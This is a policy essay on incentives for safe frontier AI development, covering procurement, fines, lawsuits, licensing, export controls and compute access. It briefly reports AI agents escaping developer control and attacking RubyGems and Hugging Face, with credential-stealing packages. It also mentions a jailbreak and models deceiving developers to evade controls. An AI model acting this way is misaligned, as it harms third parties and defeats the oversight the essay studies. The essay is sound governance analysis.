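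Anthropic's business sales grew very quickly despite the dispute. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 customers were each spending more than $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier according to 华尔街见闻. This is weak evidence that businesses reward restraint. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, is a more obvious cause, since its heaviest business users spend about 20 times as much as business users who do not have it. Lin's temporary order also suspended the harshest measures from 26 March, so the figures do not show how the full penalty would have affected sales.

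### Government purchasing as an incentive

If Anthropic's limits count as care, the Pentagon changed two payoffs in the earlier game between two companies. It lowered *b*, what a careful company gets when its rival is less careful, and raised *c* by giving business to the rival. Consumers pushed both payoffs the other way, but with far less money. Anthropic refused before the surge in downloads, so the surge cannot explain its decision, but it could make the next company slightly more willing to refuse.

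Hegseth's threat was less effective than the sums involved suggest, because the government still wanted Anthropic's products. He told the company at their February meeting that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that could help defend computer systems, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. A developer with a weaker product would have found it much harder to refuse.

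Hegseth's January order shows how public purchasing could also get developers to work more safely. It set one condition for every AI supplier, so companies knew what they had to accept and could not negotiate exceptions. A government could impose FAR.AI's minimum standard in the same way. But that standard would have to survive a change of administration, and officials would have to keep enforcing it when a less careful supplier offered them something they wanted. Congress could avoid part of this problem by prohibiting mass surveillance with AI, so that "all lawful uses" would exclude it whichever company held the contract.

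## Fines and lawsuits: when a penalty deters

Fines and lawsuits can influence companies that have little to fear from customers or critics, because a developer cannot opt out of a law as easily as it can refuse a government contract, which Anthropic has done. The laws written specifically for frontier developers are very new, and so far older laws have cost these companies much more money.

### How large a penalty has to be

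The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated lawbreaking as a decision in which people weigh what they would gain against what they expect to lose. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a penalty deters a breach if

qF > G,

where *F* is the size of the penalty, *q* is the chance of having to pay it and *G* is the gain from the breach. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a month of required safety tests. A fine of $200 million would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 25%. If regulators catch just one such breach in ten, the fine has to exceed $500 million.

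Becker's rule assumes that the company can pay. Steven Shavell examined what happens when it can't in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that causes harm *H* and has assets *A* can lose no more than the smaller of the two, so its expected liability is

q × min(H, A),

where *q* is now the chance that it causes the harm and has to pay for it. Take a developer with $20 billion in assets and a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. Even if the developer were sure to lose in court, its expected liability would be 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, while the expected damage is $5 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion would be a bargain for the public, but the company would be $800 million worse off for buying it.

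Regulators can partly avoid this problem by fining companies that lack safeguards, before anything goes wrong. If a regulator would notice a missing safeguard half the time, a $2 billion fine would add $1 billion to the expected cost of going without it. The developer would then buy the safeguard, and could afford the fine if it did not. Compulsory liability insurance could also help, because it makes more money available to pay victims.

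### What frontier developers can be fined

Three laws set fines specifically for companies that develop the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
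| Who can seek or impose it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently break the rules. It can also fine providers that obstruct the regulator, for instance by supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model.

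California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The penalty for breaking a framework makes a voluntary promise enforceable in court, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break.

New York's law is not yet in force. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It had become much milder by then. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before the changes. The final law kept a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE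 Act)*.

The American fines are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation equals about eight minutes of sales. If delaying a release by a day cost the company just 1% of that day's sales, or $1.85 million, it would save money by releasing on time and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. The fine could still hurt indirectly, because a ruling that a company had broken its own safety framework would be embarrassing and might help other people sue it.

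The EU's maximum is far more serious. A year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would be $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. However, the EU bases the maximum on revenue from the previous financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. The maximum in 2027 would depend on Anthropic's 2026 revenue, which had reached $33.3 billion by the end of September, already enough to allow a fine of about $1 billion. By Becker's rule, a $1 billion fine would deter the breach worth $50 million if the chance of paying it were above 5%.

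### How a regulator would find out

Regulators depend heavily on companies to tell them about incidents. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* compares what happened after three incidents involving OpenAI's models in 2026:

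- In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office.
- In June, there was a breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it reported this one.
- In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did report this.

OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent about RubyGems. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face break-in, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. If so, the break-in did not have to be reported, even though it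 was the best-known AI incident of the year.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. Its guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI signed both classify serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though neither is binding on a court. The Institute for Law & AI still finds the broader reading convincing, because reporting is meant to tell regulators about dangers that only the company can see.

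It is also unclear which models the Act covers. It applies to models on the EU market, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. This probably brought the incident within the Act, and the report then had to cover the internal model too. A future incident that involves only internal models might go unreported. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts testing outside the Act altogether. That would be strange, since the Act requires companies to test these models.

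California's reporting rules have a larger gap. Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over the model only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also has to report catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives the developer to get around controls, the developer has to report it only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge. An AI agent could therefore escape and attack another company without the developer having to tell the state. California's government has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of what must be reported.

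A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these cases may have been minor, but outsiders knew of only a handful.

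The EU has few people to look for incidents that companies miss or hide. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may raise the chance of detection more than the extra staff, because employees can see what happens inside their companies.

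Heavy fines for incidents can discourage companies from reporting them. Suppose an incident carries a $100 million fine and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering it without the company's help. Reporting it costs $100 million and hiding it has an expected cost of $20 million, so the company hides it. To make reporting cheaper than hiding, the regulator would need to add a fine of more than $400 million for concealment, so that 20% of the total exceeds $100 million. Alternatively, it could reduce the penalty for companies that report. Aviation regulators protect people from sanctions when they report safety problems, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests a softer version for AI, in which the AI Office treats companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

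### What regulators have done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their models' break-ins, but the AI Office reportedly found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

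In a further request in November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. A company that ignores the requests or gives misleading answers risks a fine, but after four months of questions it is not yet clear how willing the Commission is to impose one.

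California has moved faster. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The suit, which is the state's main case, relies on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. He also accuses it of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

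The older laws may cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would have. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation. Reaching that total under SB 53 would take 302 violations at the maximum penalty. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which could cost the company more than the penalties.

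New York can't yet bring cases under RAISE. The state's financial regulator will write detailed rules for the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Victims can sue even where no regulator has written a rule. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A product liability case is about whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury. Both kinds of case are difficult to prove if the harm passed through several companies, but families who blame a chatbot for a death often have the whole conversation to show a jury.

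In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed product liability claims over the app's design. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

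The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Seven more suits followed that November, some involving adults. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, with claims including negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the return of profits. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, according to the complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office. Personal liability would give him a reason to be careful even if OpenAI could easily afford the penalties.

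Both companies changed their products after they were sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls within about five weeks of the Raine suit and began working on a way to estimate users' ages. In November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This was a real sacrifice, because open-ended conversation was its main product and the company was popular with teenagers.

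The suits probably contributed to these changes, but they were not the only pressure. In September 2025 Bonta and Delaware's attorney general wrote to OpenAI's board about harm to children while both were reviewing the company's plans to restructure, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Those reviews gave OpenAI strong reasons to address their concerns. Federal regulators had also opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and Congress was holding hearings. Bonta said that month that he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response. Fourteen months later he sued the company over its agents' cyberattacks, so its response on child safety evidently had not made it careful enough about cyberattacks to satisfy him.

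The Character.AI cases ended in settlements, so no jury decided whether the company was liable or set damages for the harm. Other developers can see that such suits are dangerous, but they cannot tell how much they would save by preventing one.

### The price of pirated books

Authors had a much simpler case against Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training an AI model on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026 (*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, The Rio Times, 2026).

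Copyright law made this case unusually threatening. Owners of registered works do not have to prove their losses, because American law sets damages of at least $750 per work in ordinary cases and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 480,000 books, damages could range from $360 million to $72 billion. The upper figure would probably have ruined Anthropic at the time, so settling was attractive even if the company thought such an award unlikely. The authors could also sue as a group, which mattered because few of them could have afforded to sue alone for $3,000.

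Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was slightly more than its revenue in the quarter when it agreed to pay. A year later, the company took in that much revenue in about eight days. A developer that expected to grow as fast as Anthropic did would therefore see even a payment this large as a modest business expense. The settlement does make piracy a poor choice when a company can buy and scan the books instead, which the same judge had allowed. But it is weak evidence about whether lawsuits can deter unsafe development, where harm is harder to prove and the safe alternative may take months longer.

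### Whether certainty matters more than severity

Under Becker's rule, a 10% chance of paying $100 million deters as well as a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, since the expected penalty is $10 million either way. A government could save money by employing few inspectors and setting enormous fines. Research on crime gives good reason to doubt that this works. In his 2013 review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence.

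Near-certain punishment does not always deter people, however. A programme in Hawaii called HOPE jailed people on probation briefly almost every time they broke the rules. In the first trial, by Hawken and Kleiman (2009), participants were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. Lattimore and colleagues (2016) then tested the approach on about 1,500 people in four other places and found no clear reduction in arrests.

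Companies may respond differently from people on probation, so a study of American paper mills is more useful here. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations statewide by about two thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from mills that had not been fined but had learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Warnings and other measures without a fine had no detectable effect. Johnson similarly found that most of the benefit of press releases about dangerous workplaces came from other firms.

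If AI developers behave like the paper mills, the Commission's first fine will matter a lot, even if it is well below the maximum. There are so few frontier developers that all of them would study it. The maximum of 3% of revenue has much less effect while companies doubt that the Commission will ever use it, particularly if they expect the United States to object.

A fine that is too small won't deter even if it is certain to be imposed, as the calculation for SB 53 showed. A small fine can even encourage the behaviour it penalises. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began to charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for a service, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Frontier developers risk more damage to their reputations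 than late parents do, but they too could come to treat a $1 million fine as the price of skipping a report.

### Whether liability slows useful innovation

Companies often object that liability will stop them from developing useful products. They have a point, because a developer pays for the harm its model causes but doesn't receive all of the benefits. If a medical chatbot saves a thousand lives and causes ten deaths, its developer could face ten lawsuits and get no payment for most of the lives saved. The developer might then withdraw a product that does far more good than harm.

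The evidence suggests that the amount of liability affects how much companies innovate. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturing industries. Up to a fairly high level, higher liability costs went with more research and new products, presumably because companies were looking for safer designs. Beyond that level, they went with less innovation. Similarly, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) reports that companies patented fewer new medical devices after American states limited doctors' liability, possibly because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment.

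But in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo also found a case in which liability held back innovation. Around 1990 a small company called Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but it spent far more defending them than it had ever earned from the plastic, and it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Other suppliers withdrew too. Patenting of new implants then fell sharply compared with other medical technology.

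The same could happen in AI, where many small businesses build products on a few companies' models. If a start-up could not pay for the harm its product caused, the victims would have a strong reason to sue the model's developer, which might then refuse to supply anyone in medicine or education. Congress dealt with the implant problem in 1998 by protecting most suppliers of materials from such suits. Complete protection would be less appropriate for AI developers, because the makers of implants chose how to use DuPont's plastic and could test the result, while a start-up usually cannot retrain the model it rents or inspect how the developer tested it. A better rule would make the developer liable for faults that only it could have prevented, and the start-up liable for how it used the model.

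## Banning or licensing a kind of AI development

A company that can afford a fine or a damages award may decide to be careless and pay it. A ban is meant to remove that choice. If it does, neither company in the earlier two-company game has to trust the other.

A government can ban a use of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and leave the underlying technology legal. It can also ban building a certain kind of system, or require a licence to build or release it, as most countries do with new medicines. A company applying for a licence has to show that its product is safe enough, whereas a regulator imposing a fine has to show that the company broke a rule. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense in AI because the company knows far more about its models than the regulator does.

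The effect of a ban or licence depends heavily on which activity the law covers. A licence required only for releasing models would not have applied to the internal model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

### Penalties other than money

If the only penalty for breaking a ban is a fine, a rich company can treat the fine as the price of going ahead. Governments can back bans with penalties other than fines, such as prison for the company's managers or an order to delete a model.

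The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has ordered several companies to delete models or algorithms. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent, along with the pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years and ordered it to delete algorithms built from customers' images.

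Deletion takes away what the company gained by breaking the rule, so it could deter a frontier developer too rich to be deterred by a $1 million fine. But the commission's cases involved small models, and courts have been reluctant to go further. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy its pirated book files, but not the models it had trained. Deletion also doesn't remove the copies others may have made if the company has published the model's weights, or the staff's knowledge of how to build another model.

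### What the EU prohibits

The EU AI Act has banned a short list of practices since February 2025:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their personality or profile
- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
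- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using people's faces or other biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They gave companies until 2 December to comply. The agreement followed a scandal over such images made with xAI's Grok.

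The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. That percentage is more than twice the maximum for developers of general-purpose models. The Act does not provide for prison sentences, but authorities can order a company to withdraw a prohibited product.

Almost all of these bans concern how people use AI. The ban on collecting images of faces comes closest to a ban on building something, but it leaves facial recognition legal. Nothing on the list prevents a company from training a more capable model, however dangerous it might be. The bans also rely on terms that are hard to define. Regulators have to decide, for instance, when persuasion becomes manipulation and which harms are significant.

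### How the US held back two developers' models

US law does not require a licence to release an AI model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other partners. By its own terms, the order did not authorise any mandatory licensing. Within a month, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of another.

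On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence for an export that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Wilful violations of export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic had strong reason to comply even if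 it doubted that the order was legal.

There were good grounds to doubt the department's authority to issue the order. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also said in three opinions since 2009 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the department regularly sends similar letters to chip companies, but those letters concern particular customers. The order to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

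The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak that unlocked Fable's ability to find security flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the jailbreak was narrow, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence to contradict this account. The department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again on 26 June, and lifted all the controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

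In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI first released the model to about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, then examined the model, and OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July.

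Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had cleared the model: "No such permission is required or granted." That was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had reason to treat a request almost as an order.

The two cases show that a government can stop a release quickly without a licensing law, but they are weaker evidence that this makes developers more careful. A threat encourages care only if companies know how to avoid it, and the administration never published a standard that a model had to meet. The department's export control chief told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order to Anthropic and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. In an August letter, five Democratic senators complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And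 Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Government testing did not prevent all accidents either, since GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals that would give the government clear power to block a dangerous model. None is law. The table draws mostly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

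| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| What triggers intervention | A model that the government considers dangerous | Any planned release of an advanced model | Any planned internal or external use of a frontier model |
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
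| Who decides | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary, using government safety standards |
| Consequences for the company | An order blocking the model | No release without approval | An order blocking the model, civil penalties, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |

MONITOR would create a true licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the administration's current approach official, but companies would at least know in advance that they needed approval. FRONTIER is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, an earlier version, introduced in July, would have overridden some new state laws on auditing and incident reporting. None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws.

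The July version of FRONTIER also had a useful definition of a "critical safety incident". The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan counts any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The draft that the bill grew from did not require actual harm either, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's narrower definition lets a company leave many losses of control unreported.

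SAFE AI goes furthest, because it could restrict development as well as release. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in AI. Maloy is the only Republican behind the draft, so its chances are uncertain.

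A licensing system also needs enough qualified staff. In a critique of another plan for testing models before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the testing is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. With too few testers, the agency would have to delay safe models or approve dangerous ones without testing them properly. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

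A company can sincerely support licensing and still prefer a version that would rarely stop its own products. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Four months later, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

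### Calls to ban superintelligence

Other proposals would stop some AI from being built. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement is only a few lines long and leaves others to decide who would judge whether scientists agreed, how to recognise a forbidden project, and what the penalty would be. Its brevity and lack of detail helped very different people to sign it.

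Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to supply those details in a draft treaty in November 2025. The institute is a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. By common estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times the upper limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. An international body led by the United States and China would inspect large groups of chips. Countries that broke the rules, or refused to join and went ahead with banned training, could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on their data centres. An earlier draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023) also relies on a worldwide limit on training.

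### When no payment is enough

The best argument for a ban is that some harms cannot be compensated. If people permanently lose control of AI, there may be no court left to hear a claim for damages, so the law has to apply before the harm happens.

Regulators can act before harm occurs without banning development. They can fine companies for missing safeguards, and licensing is enough if a company can produce good evidence that its model is safe. A complete ban makes sense only if no available evidence would be convincing, or if the regulator would be too weak or too slow to check it. People who think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence believe that no evidence of safety would be convincing today. If they are right, a licensing office would have to refuse every application to build one.

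A ban also works only if regulators can tell what it forbids. Superintelligence is hard to define in advance because its abilities become clear only after someone has built it. The treaty drafts therefore limit the computation used in training, which officials can measure beforehand. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years. The limit would have to fall just as fast, and would cover more and more harmless projects.

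The authorities must also be able to find people who break the ban. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it is much harder to hide than most software, at least while the limit is high. A new training method, or dangerous work on an existing model, is easier to hide.

Finally, a ban has to cover other countries too. If one country stops and others do not, the ban may only change who builds the dangerous system first. Frontier developers make the same point about pausing alone. The draft treaties address this problem, but no major AI power has adopted one.

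### The case of the gene-edited babies

In biology, a government has punished a scientist for crossing an agreed line. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as unsafe and unnecessary. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

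The punishment shows that a country with a strong interest in a technology may still jail one of its pioneers. It probably made other researchers more cautious, and nobody is publicly known to have produced another gene-edited baby since a third child from the same experiment. But we can't separate the effect of the prison sentence from that of the outrage among scientists, which came first.

The case is much less encouraging about prevention. China had barred researchers from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy since 2003, but its rules set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to charge He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. He had used a forged ethics approval, and several foreign scientists knew of his plans but did not stop him. The authorities acted only after a journalist found records of the clinical trial and He Jiankui announced the births. China later made implanting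 edited embryos a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison.

A ban on dangerous AI would face far more commercial pressure than the ban on gene-edited babies. In 2018 there was no large market for gene-edited babies, and no army wanted them. Parents who carry a genetic disease can often have a healthy child by screening embryos instead, so most of them lost little from the ban. Frontier developers earn billions of dollars from increasingly capable models, and governments want those models for defence. But He Jiankui needed only a small laboratory and a few willing couples, while a frontier developer needs a data centre. Training a forbidden model may therefore be easier to detect than editing an embryo, even though more people would want to train one.

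### The costs of a ban

The most certain downside of a ban is losing whatever good the technology would have done. Even a short restriction can have this effect. OpenAI complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that limiting access kept its best tools from people who defend computer systems. Anthropic said the order of 12 June had made it withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

Licensing can also do harm. After the United States began to require proof in 1962 that new medicines worked, the number approved each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the fall had begun before the law, and that many of the missing medicines would have been useless. Even so, licensing officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a harmful product they approve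 but will rarely notice a useful one they reject.

Companies may also move abroad. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up backed by Altman that studies embryo editing, had looked for countries that allow it, including the United Arab Emirates. Frontier developers would find it harder to leave, because they would need chips, electricity and specialist staff in the new country. The government of a large market can also refuse products from companies that break its rules, wherever they are based. The more immediate risk is that customers leave. The five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions could push businesses towards Chinese models that seem cheaper and more reliably available.

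Some projects may become more secret instead of stopping. A researcher who breaks a ban will not publish results, invite outside testers or report an accident. If a licence covers only released models, even a company that obeys the law has a reason to hide more, because it could avoid inspection by keeping its strongest model for its own research. SAFE AI would reduce this danger by requiring tests before internal use, but it would still depend on the company to tell the evaluators which models it has.

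## How access to compute could reward safe conduct

A reward for safe conduct gives a company a reason to show that it qualifies, whereas the threat of a ban gives it a reason to hide its work. Compute makes a good reward because almost every frontier developer wants more of it and most depend on other companies to supply it.

### Why compute and not data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other things a developer needs. Two of its authors, Brundage and Hadfield, also worked on the 2019 paper that proposed the four incentives. The table gives the 2024 paper's ratings.

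| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How easily outsiders can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| How easily a supplier can withhold it | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| How easily outsiders can count it | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| How concentrated its supply is | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

A supplier can only reward people with something it can keep from everyone else. Once someone has published an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it almost for free. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A company that shares a secret algorithm with a chosen partner can't make the partner forget it later, but the owner of a chip can disconnect a user.

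Compute is easy to detect because the data centres it needs are large and use a lot of electricity, and easy to count because each type of chip has a known speed. If a supplier promises a developer 10% more compute, both can check whether it has arrived.

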